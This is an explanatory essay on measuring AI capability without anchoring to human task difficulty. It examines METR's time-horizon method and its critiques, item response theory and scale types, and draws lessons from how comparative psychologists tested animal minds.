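# Designing AI capability measures that are not anchored to human difficulty

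## What a capability measure is and what it means to anchor it to humans

A capability measure is a number, or a small set of numbers, that describes what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Developers use these measures to compare systems, governments use them when writing rules for powerful systems, and forecasters extrapolate them to estimate when AI systems will be able to do dangerous things. Many of the best-known measures grade tasks by how hard they are for people, for example by how long a professional needs to finish them.

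Forecasting is the most demanding use of such a scale. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes safety frameworks in which some developers specify in advance which capabilities would be intolerably risky without safeguards. One example is helping people with little technical training build and use biological or nuclear weapons. Anyone predicting when a system will reach such a threshold has to place the threshold and the systems on the same scale. Human difficulty can serve as that scale as long as AI systems fail more often at tasks that people find harder. It works poorly for a system whose pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unlike any person's, and it can't be measured for tasks that no person can do, because there are no human completion times to record or successes to count.

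### Capability, performance and difficulty

*Performance* is what a system achieved on a test under that test's conditions. *Capability* is what it would reliably achieve under suitable conditions when it is trying. A violinist with cold hands may perform badly, but her capability has not changed. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a similar philosophical account, in which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The meaning of "trying" for a machine is open to dispute. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, takes it to mean producing output that an observer would best describe as aimed at the task.

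The gap between the two can mislead careful scientists. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. The psychologist Jean Piaget saw that infants under about nine months do not search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and he concluded that they do not know the toy still exists. Many later researchers argued that the infants may know it does, but forget to search or fail to coordinate the movements.

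Evaluators see only performance, so to infer capability they need to know how hard the tasks were. In Burden's example, a system that solved 80% of a set of mazes is probably better than one that solved 50%, but both may be poor at mazes if these ones were trivially easy. An evaluator could instead report the size of the largest maze that the system reliably solves, which, unlike the percentage, should not change when somebody adds easy mazes to the set. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, writes the usual score as an average of the expected results on the tasks, weighted by each task's share of the test. The test's designer chooses the shares, so the score depends partly on the designer's choices.

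A task's *difficulty* is a number chosen so that the higher it is, the less likely a specified kind of test-taker is to succeed. For human high jumpers, the height of the bar is one such number. The kind of test-taker must be specified because the same task can be hard for one and easy for another. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for most people and trivial for a computer, which may still fail to understand a joke that a child would.

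The evidence is mixed on how far people and AI systems find the same problems hard. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used the results of thousands of language models to estimate how hard the questions in six datasets were for the models, and compared these estimates with indicators such as school grade, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps. Most of the correlations were weak. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty for the models at 0.49 in one set of mathematics problems and at −0.08 in another. But indicators like school grade are crude proxies for how well people actually do. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) scored the relative difficulty of individual puzzles for people and for three AI systems. Averaged over five families of puzzle, the human scores correlated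 with those of the AI systems at 0.59 to 0.72, about as well as the AI systems' scores correlated with one another.

*Generality* is how evenly a system succeeds across different kinds of task of the same difficulty. A handyman who can wire a socket, plaster a wall and mend a tap, all to a modest standard, is more general than a brilliant electrician who can only wire the socket. Researchers have expressed this idea as a formula.

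### What the numbers can carry

The standard classification of scales comes from the psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. An *ordinal* scale gives only order. Finishing places in a race, for example, show who came in before whom but not by how much. On an *interval* scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps stand for equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 degrees is therefore not twice as hot as one at 30. A *ratio* scale, such as duration, also has a true zero, so a two-hour film is twice as long as a one-hour film.

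Stevens classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing their meaning. Numbers on an ordinal scale can be changed in any way that preserves their order. Numbers on an interval scale can only be multiplied by a positive constant and have a constant added, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Numbers on a ratio scale can only be multiplied by a positive constant.

Benchmark scores meet this standard less well than they appear to. Lewis (2026) observes in *General capability* that a pupil who gets six marks out of ten has 50% more marks than one who gets four, but nobody would conclude that the first pupil is 50% better at mathematics. The marks form a ratio scale of marks, but only an ordinal scale of mathematical ability. An ordinal scale is enough to establish that one system has passed another, but forecasting a date requires extending a trend. A straight line through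 the scores will generally reach a threshold on a different date from a straight line through their logarithms, and an ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer either line. Lewis concludes that no existing measure is an interval scale of AI capability itself. Stevens was less strict, and conceded that psychologists often get fruitful results when they treat the steps between ordinal scores as equal.

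### The logistic model

Most attempts to get beyond raw scores use some version of one equation:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(ability − difficulty)))

P(success) is the chance that a particular system completes a particular task. *Ability* is a number that represents the system's capability, and *difficulty* is a number assigned to the task. Both are on the same scale, so we can subtract one from the other to get the gap between them. The function exp raises 2.718… to the power in the brackets, and the formula as a whole turns a gap of any size into a probability between 0 and 1. The slope, *a*, sets how sharply that probability changes with the gap.

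When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50% whatever the slope. With a = 1, a system succeeds 73% of the time when it is one unit above the task, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below. With a = 3, the curve is steeper, and a lead of one unit gives 95%. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Chess ratings work the same way, with an opponent in place of the task.

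Statisticians can also use the equation to estimate abilities and difficulties, by finding the values that best fit a table of which systems passed which tasks. This technique is called item response theory. Adding ten to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction, so the zero is arbitrary and the scale is at best an interval scale. Even the equal intervals depend on the choice of this S-shaped curve, the *link function*, and Lewis notes that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well.

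The model also comes from testing people and carries assumptions from that setting. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that such theories treat whatever ability and difficulty leave unexplained as random noise. That is fairly reasonable when a person does worse because of a bad morning. But an AI system's results can shift systematically with a question's wording or formatting, or with the system's settings, and averaging over more questions written in the same style will not remove such a shift.

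### Three human anchors

An *anchor* is an outside quantity used to express difficulty or capability. Horsepower, for example, expresses an engine's output in terms of a horse's working rate. This is harmless because the horse and the engine deliver the same physical quantity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes "capability anchoring" for AI. The analyst first estimates task difficulties and AI abilities, then learns how difficulty depends on the anchor, and finally expresses each system's ability as the anchor value at which the system has a 50% chance of success.

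The most influential anchor is currently human time, or how long a person with the relevant skills takes to complete a task. The research non-profit METR uses it for its "time horizons". Time has a true zero and an obvious meaning, and it can be used for tasks that take anywhere from seconds to months. But how long a task takes depends on who does it. Lewis cites METR's finding that its own engineers completed maintenance tasks on its code about ten times faster than the engineers it had recruited to provide completion times.

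One can also grade a task by the share of people who succeed at it. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) did this for word puzzles and found moderate agreement between people and language models overall, with some large exceptions. About 83% of people found the word "loll", but the models missed it 98% of the time. This measure doesn't require timing anyone, but its scale stops at 0% and 100%. If nobody succeeds, the share is zero whether the task is slightly or vastly beyond human ability.

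Licensing bodies set a pass mark at the score experts think a competent professional should reach. Developers have applied this standard to AI systems by giving them medical licensing exams. When a human passes, that is decent evidence of many abilities the exam doesn't test, because somebody who has learnt that much medicine has usually learnt the rest of the job along the way. Mitchell warns that such assumptions need not hold for a system that can memorise on a vast scale or retrieve answers to similar questions. A pass mark also doesn't distinguish a system that barely passes from one that answers every question correctly.

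Anchoring a measure to humans is different from reporting a human score beside the AI's. Mitchell's group gave people and AI models a set of visual puzzles and asked them to state the rule behind each answer. When the models produced the right answer, they stated a correct, intended rule about 70% of the time, against about 90% for people. The 70% would be the same without the human figure, because people served only as a comparison. A time horizon, however, can't be calculated without human timings, and using timings from slower workers would lengthen every system's horizon even though the systems hadn't changed.

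A measure can also be partly anchored to humans. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates the difficulty of tasks from the results of AI models and only then converts it into human time, partly because repeated human studies cannot keep pace with new benchmarks. If the human workers were slower, the reported times would change but the ranking of the AI systems would not. An evaluator can therefore use a difficulty scale that doesn't depend on human performance and still report it in human time.

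### A system that no single human time describes

Suppose a test has equal numbers of tasks that take people 1, 10 and 100 minutes. System A passes 40% of the 1-minute tasks, 90% of the 10-minute tasks and 60% of the 100-minute tasks. System B passes 95%, 65% and 30%, respectively. Both average 63%. We can then fit the logistic model to each system's results, using the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

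| Human time | A: actual | A: fitted | B: actual | B: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 40% | 53% | 95% | 93% |
| 10 minutes | 90% | 64% | 65% | 69% |
| 100 minutes | 60% | 73% | 30% | 28% |
| Human time at which the curve gives 50% | | 31 seconds | | 29 minutes |

For System B, the curve stays within four percentage points of the results. "29 minutes" is a fair summary because the system mostly succeeds on tasks shorter than that and mostly fails on longer ones.

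For System A, the same arithmetic produces a useless figure of 31 seconds. The best-fitting curve *rises* with human time (the slope a is negative), so it predicts success rates above 50% for tasks longer than 31 seconds. A forecaster who read the figure in the ordinary way would judge a 100-minute task to be far out of reach, but the system completes six in ten of them. Forbidding a negative slope does not help, because the best remaining fit is a flat line at 63%, which never crosses 50%. Calling System A a 100-minute system because it passes more than half of the longest tasks would ignore that it fails most of the one-minute ones. The average success rate is also unreliable because it depends on the mix of tasks. Doubling the number of 10-minute tasks raises it to 70%, while doubling the number of one-minute tasks instead lowers it to 58%.

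The problem comes from anchoring to human time. By the definition above, human time is not a difficulty for System A, because the system's success does not become less likely as human time rises. Three separate pass rates describe the system well enough, but any single human time leaves out what a forecaster would want to know.

Real systems are rarely this perverse. On METR's software tasks, Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes people predicts AI success well overall, but hardly at all for tasks that take between about 2 and 30 minutes. The relationship is weaker in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate a computer. There, 76% of the tasks in the hardest category for people were also hard for the agents, but so were 44% of the tasks in the easiest category. Human difficulty labels therefore track AI difficulty in general but predict it poorly for any one task.

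Lewis suggests that such a profile looks jagged, and a person's looks smooth, because the human profile is our default frame of reference, and imagines a bat scientist's verdict: "Humans: astonishing vision, but atrocious biosonar". Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) similarly object in *Just aware enough* that the phrase "human-level" presupposes a single dimension of comparison.

Researchers who study animals have long had to compare the minds of species such as crows and octopuses, which differ in their bodies, their social lives and the problems they must solve to survive. They have also had to learn when a failure reflects the test rather than the animal, as it would if a dog failed a written intelligence test (Burden's example).

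Evaluators of AI systems have four main alternatives to the human anchor. They can compute difficulty from the task itself, estimate it from AI systems' own results, describe the task's demands, or measure capability in units of real-world effect.

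## Measuring AI by human working time

METR introduced the time horizon, now the best-known way of expressing AI capability in human terms, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted a measure that could put GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, on the same chart as the newest systems. Ordinary benchmarks couldn't do this because AI systems too quickly became too capable for each one.

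A system with a time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The calculation does not include how long the AI takes, although readers often mistake the figure for the length of time the system can work by itself.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

The calculation starts with a set of tasks that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues used 170. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a person at most 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, take a person from a minute to about 30 hours. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours. The remaining seven are machine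 learning research problems, each meant to take an expert eight hours.

People then do the tasks while being timed. METR used professionals who knew the field but had no inside knowledge of the project, and collected more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. METR takes a task's human time to be the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For attempts of one hour and four hours, this gives two hours, while the ordinary average gives two and a half. Where METR couldn't get valid timings, an expert supplied the human time. According to Nguyen and Fithian, experts did this for 29% of the 228 tasks in the enlarged 2026 version of the suite.

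Next, each AI system attempts the same tasks from the same instructions, usually several times, because it may succeed on one run and fail on the next. The analyst then fits a curve to each system's results:

log-odds of success = α − β × log₂(human time in minutes)

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds of success, so zero means an even chance. α is the system's log-odds on one-minute tasks, and β is how much the log-odds drop each time the human time doubles. This is the logistic model from item response theory, except that METR bases each task's difficulty on how long it takes humans instead of estimating it from the test results.

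Suppose a system has α = 3.6 and β = 0.6. Its log-odds of success are zero when log₂ of the human time in minutes is 6, so its 50% time horizon is 64 minutes. It has a 77% chance of success on a 16-minute task and a 23% chance on one that takes a little over four hours. Its 80% horizon, where the log-odds are 1.39, is about 13 minutes. This gap between the two horizons is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons.

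In early 2025 the best system tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. Frontier systems' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster from 2024.

### The case for human time

Almost everyone has a better sense of what a day's work is than of what 71% on a coding benchmark means. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a member of METR's staff, considers human time the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. Human time can also cover tasks of very different lengths. The longest task in the original suite took people about 100,000 times as long as the shortest, so one chart can show seven years of AI systems.

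Both advantages depend on human time being closely related to AI success, as it is on software tasks. METR (2025), in a summary of the original paper, reports that the time experts needed strongly predicted whether a model would complete a task. Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed the data in order to criticise the method, agree. METR suggests that this is because AI agents often have the skill for each single step but struggle to string many steps together. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete ten steps in a row 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only 37% of the time. Longer tasks tend to have more steps, so they should be harder for such a system even if no single step is.

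The trend can also hold despite large errors in the individual figures. If every human time in the suite were ten times too long, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would not change. At one doubling every seven months, a tenfold error shifts the estimated date at which a system reaches a given horizon by just under two years.

Kwa and colleagues also examined whether the trend depended on the test problems being tidy. They rated the longer tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Among tasks that take humans the same amount of time, AI systems did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy tasks.

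These strengths explain the measure's influence. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the forecasting group AI Futures Project calling the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, few tasks in the suite were still too hard for the best systems. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval that Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. When a system completes most of the tasks, the estimate of where its success rate falls to 50% depends on the few hard ones that remain.

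In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR on November 20, 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present new results and warn that measurement is also becoming more difficult. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by the news site The Information that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year, compared with a little over threefold at the original rate. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

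The update extends the scale with tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes their human times as estimates. METR was already relying on estimates at the top of the scale. In January, METR (2026) disclosed that it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that take eight hours or more. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours of specialist time, so timing 31 such tasks would take nearly 5,000 hours, about twice as many as METR collected for its entire original study. As AI systems improve, the part of the scale that matters most therefore depends less on measured times and more on people's judgment of how long a task would take.

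METR also added open-ended tasks that call for judgment, and the models did worse than people on them. One task was to score philosophical arguments. Another was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the models' designs useful. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. Designing a useful evaluation may take a researcher no longer than a week, yet systems with horizons of about a week failed at it. So two tasks can take people the same amount of time but differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. One likely reason is that developers train models by reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

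### Whose time counts

An hour of work is a fixed unit only if we specify who is working. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's code, and their AI results fitted the contractors' times. A one-hour task in METR's sense may therefore take somebody who already knows the code only three to twelve minutes. An employer who wants to know whether an AI system can replace an experienced maintainer would need to correct for this difference.

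METR's formula also treats each human time as exactly known, although it may come from a few attempts or from an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, which widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%. The people METR timed also work at different speeds, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

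METR also leaves out failed attempts when it averages human completion times. In the largest part of the original suite, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. The people who failed would presumably have needed longer, so the recorded times are probably too short. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the failures, horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

None of these changes moved the doubling time by more than 10%. This is good evidence for the trend, but ErnestScribbler acknowledges one gap that could not be tested without more data from METR. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, the error would grow with task length and change the doubling time. For example, if the frontier horizon rose from one hour to 16 hours in 20 months, it doubled four times, once every five months. But if the engineers who did the 16-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks, the slower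 engineers would have needed 32 hours for the same work, and the true rise would be five doublings at four months each.

### Converting minutes into difficulty

Even with perfect timings, METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on 26 AI systems and the 228 tasks of the 2026 suite by separating capability anchoring into three steps. The first step estimates difficulties and abilities, which doesn't require human times. The second fits a curve that converts human time into difficulty, and the third uses that curve in reverse to express each ability in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's curve can bend or flatten but never fall, whereas METR's formula permits only a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

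The fitted curve was close to the straight line over most of its length, but it was almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where human time hardly predicts AI success. A system whose ability is just below the difficulty of these tasks gets a horizon of about two minutes, and one just above it gets about 30, so a small improvement can raise a system's horizon from one to the other. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump.

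Their curve predicted results on tasks held out of the fitting better than the straight line did, on all 12 scores. Much of the gain came from six systems of roughly GPT-4's era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest systems, so the correction changes estimates of past AI progress more than the present estimate. But difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line when METR adds tasks that take several days or weeks. If the curve has another flat stretch there, a modest improvement could look like a leap from days to weeks, and if it turns steep, a real advance could barely raise the measured horizon.

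Nguyen and Fithian also list five questions for anyone who wants to express AI capability in an outside unit:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work that the measure is meant to be about?
2. Do one ability for each system and one difficulty for each task describe the results well?
3. Does the outside unit have an objective meaning that stays the same from task to task, and is the measurement of it accurate?
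4. Does the unit predict which tasks AI systems find hard?
5. Does a step of a given size mean the same thing everywhere on the scale?

They test only the last two questions and assume that the answer to the others is yes. The contractors and maintainers already cast doubt on whether an hour means the same thing from task to task. Nguyen and Fithian's data also suggest that a single ability number for each system and a single difficulty number for each task leave something out. If METR's fitted curves gave the right probabilities and repeated runs were independent, a system's attempts at a given task should have been all successes or all failures about 60% of the time. The actual share was 83%. Particular systems seem to be consistently good or bad at particular tasks in ways that the two numbers don't capture. Running a system ten times on one task therefore gives less information about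 its capability than running it once on each of ten tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian also compared the abilities, before any conversion into minutes, with METR's published horizons. When they shifted and rescaled the abilities to fit the logarithmic axis of METR's chart, the two sets of points almost coincided, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. The abilities came closer to METR's horizons than their own improved horizons did. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR's method may inadvertently be estimating a general software ability and then expressing it in minutes. The match would not have been so close if the conversion curve had been further from a straight line. Still, the order of the systems and the shape of the trend can be recovered almost entirely from AI results, with human timings mainly supplying the unit.

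### Beyond software

The strong link between human time and AI success may be specific to software. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that found a much weaker link in other domains. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), Kwa and Cheng of METR tried to repeat the analysis on new sets of tasks. Human time had little correlation with AI success on questions about videos, and they doubted that the time horizon was a sound measure there. This makes sense, since a person has to watch a long video to answer even a simple question about it. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), Mertens and colleagues found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

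Low correlation does not rule out measuring capability in these areas. Nguyen and Fithian point out that a single scale of difficulty may still describe the AI results well, and that human time may be the wrong label for it. They add that human time may not be the best label in robotics.

Software work inside companies is a harder case for METR, because its suite is supposed to represent similar work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes much of the gap to benchmarks that favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong.

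The comparison is rough, partly because Naam derives the METR-style horizons from a separate index of benchmark scores. Some of the gap may also come from employees asking for things that can't be done, an objection Naam addresses. If more than a fifth of requests at every length were impossible, even a perfect system would have no 80% horizon. Still, the ratios are so large that a horizon from METR's suite is not a reliable guide to the length of job one can safely hand over at work.

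Kwa and colleagues at METR wrote that time horizons can differ by a large constant factor between domains and between groups of human workers. Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, complained in an interview quoted by the journalist Derek Thompson that people are "reading too much into the graph".

### Whether the exponential describes people

Lewis accepts METR's measurements and questions what their shape means. The argument begins with people. Somebody who knows the multiplication table answers "seven times eight" in a second, a child who has not learnt it needs perhaps a minute, and a question from a doctoral exam in mathematics might keep a competent amateur busy for weeks. These times differ by factors of thousands or millions, but few of us would say that the doctoral student is a million times better at mathematics than the child. Lewis proposes that the time a person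 needs grows exponentially with the gap between the task's difficulty and the person's ability:

human time ∝ 10^(difficulty − ability)

On this scale, each extra unit of difficulty makes a task take people ten times as long. If an AI system's capability rose by exactly one unit a year, its time horizon would grow tenfold a year, doubling about every 3.6 months. The chart would show a steep exponential even though the AI's capability rose linearly, because human working time grows exponentially with difficulty.

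Several findings support the first part of this argument. Psychologists commonly model the time people take to answer test questions this way, with differences in ability multiplying the time. METR's data look similar, both in the spread of times when several people attempt the same task and in the gap between contractors and maintainers. Lewis also compares each system's horizon with the plain percentage of METR's tasks it completes. Each additional six percentage points corresponds to roughly one doubling of the horizon, so a steady rise in the percentage appears as exponential growth in the horizon, which is measured in minutes.

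Treating the minutes as amounts of capability gives odd results. Lewis compares Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 293 minutes, with its successor Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of 719. The upgrade added 426 minutes, so if capability were proportional to the horizon, it would have added more capability than all previous AI research combined. This comparison is fragile because the interval around the Opus 4.6 figure is wide, and with 80% horizons the upgrade is only 40% as large as everything before it. But any exponential trend will produce more examples. By the same measure, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

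Lewis does not claim to prove that the logarithm is the true scale. Time itself may be the right scale for capability, and our intuitions may compress it as our ears compress loudness. For some purposes, time is clearly the right measure. A firm that pays by the hour saves twice as much when a system takes over a two-hour job instead of a one-hour job. Still, the argument does undermine the step from "horizons are growing exponentially" to "AI is getting exponentially more capable". The evidence for the first statement is good, but the second also needs an assumption about how capability relates to time, which the timings can't establish.

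Lewis has a separate explanation for the apparent acceleration in 2024. METR's suite combines one-step tasks with much longer ones, which separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply. Two systems that get each step right 98% and 99% of the time would score almost the same on one-step tasks, but they would complete a 50-step task 36% and 61% of the time. Steady improvement would therefore seem to speed up once systems had mastered the short tasks and their scores began to depend on the long ones. Lewis finds that the trend bends at about that point, when systems complete roughly a quarter of the suite, and makes a similar point about indexes that combine many benchmarks.

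Combining the two kinds of task can also make a model's time horizon fall when its results improve. When Lewis altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every short task it had failed, its time horizon fell by about 25%, because the best-fitting curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues partly checked this by repeating their analysis without the one-step tasks. Growth between 2023 and 2025 came within 11% of the rate for the whole period since 2019, so the one-step tasks did not create the exponential trend. But the check stops in early 2025, too soon to determine how much of the later acceleration comes from the AI systems and how much from the way METR assembled its suite.

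## How animal researchers learned to test minds unlike ours

People judged other minds by human standards long before there were AI systems to test. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike brought the study of animal intelligence into the laboratory by giving fishes, chickens, cats, dogs and monkeys similar tasks. Bitterman recounts in *The Comparative Analysis of Learning* (1975) that the monkeys seemed to learn more than the cats, and faster.

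Later psychologists measured animals against people more openly. Harlow and Settlage (1934), in *Comparative behavior of primates. VII*, laid out several strings in front of monkeys, baited one with a piece of apple and let the animal pull. When the strings cross, the monkey has to trace the baited one by eye before pulling. Harlow and Settlage concluded that monkeys were far better at this than other mammals, and about as good as three-year-old children.

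Tests of whether an animal knows that a hidden object still exists have a similar origin in Piaget's work on infants, according to *In what sense are dogs special?*, a review of research on dogs. *Object permanence in domestic cats (Felis catus) using violation-of-expectancy* describes the six stages that researchers still use. At stage 4, an infant finds a toy it watched somebody hide. At stage 6, which infants reach at 18 to 24 months, an infant finds a toy that somebody moved while the toy was hidden, usually inside a container. An animal's stage is therefore in effect the age at which human infants reach it.

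The resulting rankings were mostly consistent across tests. Duke Health describes a project that sorted hundreds of published primate studies into nine kinds of test, including crossed strings, and found only a few cases in which two species swapped places from one test to another. We would expect this if some primates are cleverer than others in general, but also if the same handicap affected a species across tests.

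### Two failures and a false success

Gibbons had such a handicap, because their long, hooked fingers are good for swinging through trees but poor at picking a thin string off a flat surface. Early experimenters laid the strings flat, the gibbons did badly, and psychologists judged them backward for apes. In 1967 Benjamin Beck raised the strings to about the height of the gibbons' shoulders, where they could hook them easily. The gibbons then solved the problems about as well as chimpanzees, without a long period of trial and error. They struggled mainly with one arrangement, in which they had to move the food further away before they could pull it in. So once the strings suited their hands, the remaining errors came from the difficulty of the problem. Scientific American's *Making the Case That Animals Are Impressively Smart* retells the story from a book by the primatologist Frans de Waal,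 with sticks in place of strings.

Dogs seemed unable to reach stage 6. In the standard test, the experimenter puts a treat in a small container, carries it behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. A dog that can mentally track the treat should look behind the screen. Dogs often didn't, and early researchers concluded that they could not track an object they couldn't see. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, explain that the moving container distracted the dogs, which tracked it instead of the treat. Corsin Müller and colleagues (2014) had tested this with an easier version in which the dogs could see where the treat went. Even then, the dogs searched less accurately when the experimenter used a container.

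Holly Miller and colleagues (2009) tried a different design. They hid a treat in one of two containers at the ends of a beam and then rotated the beam. After a quarter turn, the dogs went to the correct container. After a half turn, when each container stood where the other had been, the dogs failed. But they succeeded when the experimenters kept the beam still and led them halfway around it, so the beam's half turn had probably confused them. Voudouris and colleagues report that several independent measures now suggest that dogs do keep track of hidden objects.

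The horse Clever Hans misled people in the other direction. In Berlin in the early 1900s, Hans answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A panel of experts found no trickery, partly because he also answered strangers when his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner. Hans was right nearly every time when the questioner knew the answer, but less than one time in ten when nobody present did. He also did badly when blinkers hid the questioner from him. Pfungst worked out that people unknowingly leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof and straightened up a little when the taps reached the right number, which was when Hans stopped. Hans was very good at reading human posture, and the test had measured that instead of arithmetic.

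The gibbons' test contained an obstacle unrelated to the problem, and Hans's test contained a clue to the answer. The percentage of correct answers would not have revealed either fault. Beck and Pfungst each found the fault by changing one feature of the test and seeing whether performance changed.

### Bitterman's systematic variation

Bitterman developed this approach into a general method. He used the term *contextual variable* for anything besides the ability under study that might make one species do worse than another. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, quote his examples from 1965: what the test demands of the animal's senses and movements, how hungry the animal is, and how attractive it finds the reward. Bitterman argued that we have no way to make these equal for both species. It is unclear how an experimenter could make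 a rat and a fish equally hungry, or decide how many worms are worth as much to a goldfish as a food pellet is to a rat.

His alternative was to vary the conditions within each species. For example, psychologists had found that rats rewarded on a random half of their training runs usually keep running longer after the food stops than rats rewarded every time. African mouthbreeders, a kind of fish, did the opposite in a similar experiment. A difference in hunger between the fish and the rats might have explained this, so the experimenters kept some fish moderately hungry and others much hungrier. The fish rewarded every time persisted longer at both levels, so hunger is unlikely to explain the difference from rats. This reasoning doesn't require deciding when a fish is as hungry as a rat, as long as the hunger levels tested cover a wide enough range.

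Bitterman acknowledged that this requires many experiments. Six variables with three levels each give 729 combinations, and the variables may interact, so testing them one at a time is not enough. Researchers can test only a sample of the combinations and may miss the one that matters. Bitterman argued that when one species shows an effect and another doesn't, the difference becomes more believable if it holds across a wider range of conditions. If an effect is unreliable even in rats, its absence from two experiments with fish is weak evidence that the species differ.

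Evolutionary relationships can also reduce the amount of testing needed. If rats and monkeys show an effect that intensive research has failed to find in goldfish or pigeons, Bitterman would need less evidence to conclude that turtles lack it too. He admits that this inference can be wrong, because a species can lose an ability its ancestors had or evolve one independently.

### Macphail's null hypothesis

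In the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail went further. His *null hypothesis* was that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, either in kind or in degree. Two species differ in kind if one has a mental mechanism that the other lacks, and in degree if both have the mechanism but one uses it more efficiently. This hypothesis shifted the burden of proof, so a researcher who found that monkeys outperformed pigeons had to attribute the result to a difference in test conditions until they could show otherwise. The idea was unpopular. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, recall that two commentators called it "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition".

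Research on pigeons gave Macphail's rule some of its best support. In a matching task, the animal sees a sample picture, such as a circle, and then must choose the circle over a vertical line. The experimenter later switches to new pictures, such as red and green patches. An animal that has learnt "choose the one that matches" should do well immediately, while one that has memorised what to do with circles and lines should have to start again. Chimpanzees and monkeys transferred well to the new pictures. Most early studies of pigeons found no transfer, or only weak evidence of it.

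Colombo and Scarf describe two changes that closed the gap. In one study, pigeons that had to peck the sample 10 or 20 times before the choices appeared transferred to new pictures, while those that pecked it once or not at all did not. The extra pecks probably made the birds treat the sample as a separate thing to match, rather than as part of one large pattern. A second team also required 20 pecks, but its pigeons still failed. It had trained them with two pictures, whereas the first team had used three. Two pictures can form only four arrangements of a sample and two choices, which a pigeon can memorise, but three can form 12. After training with three pictures and 20 pecks, the second team's pigeons transferred about as well as monkeys, and both species failed on a harder kind of transfer.

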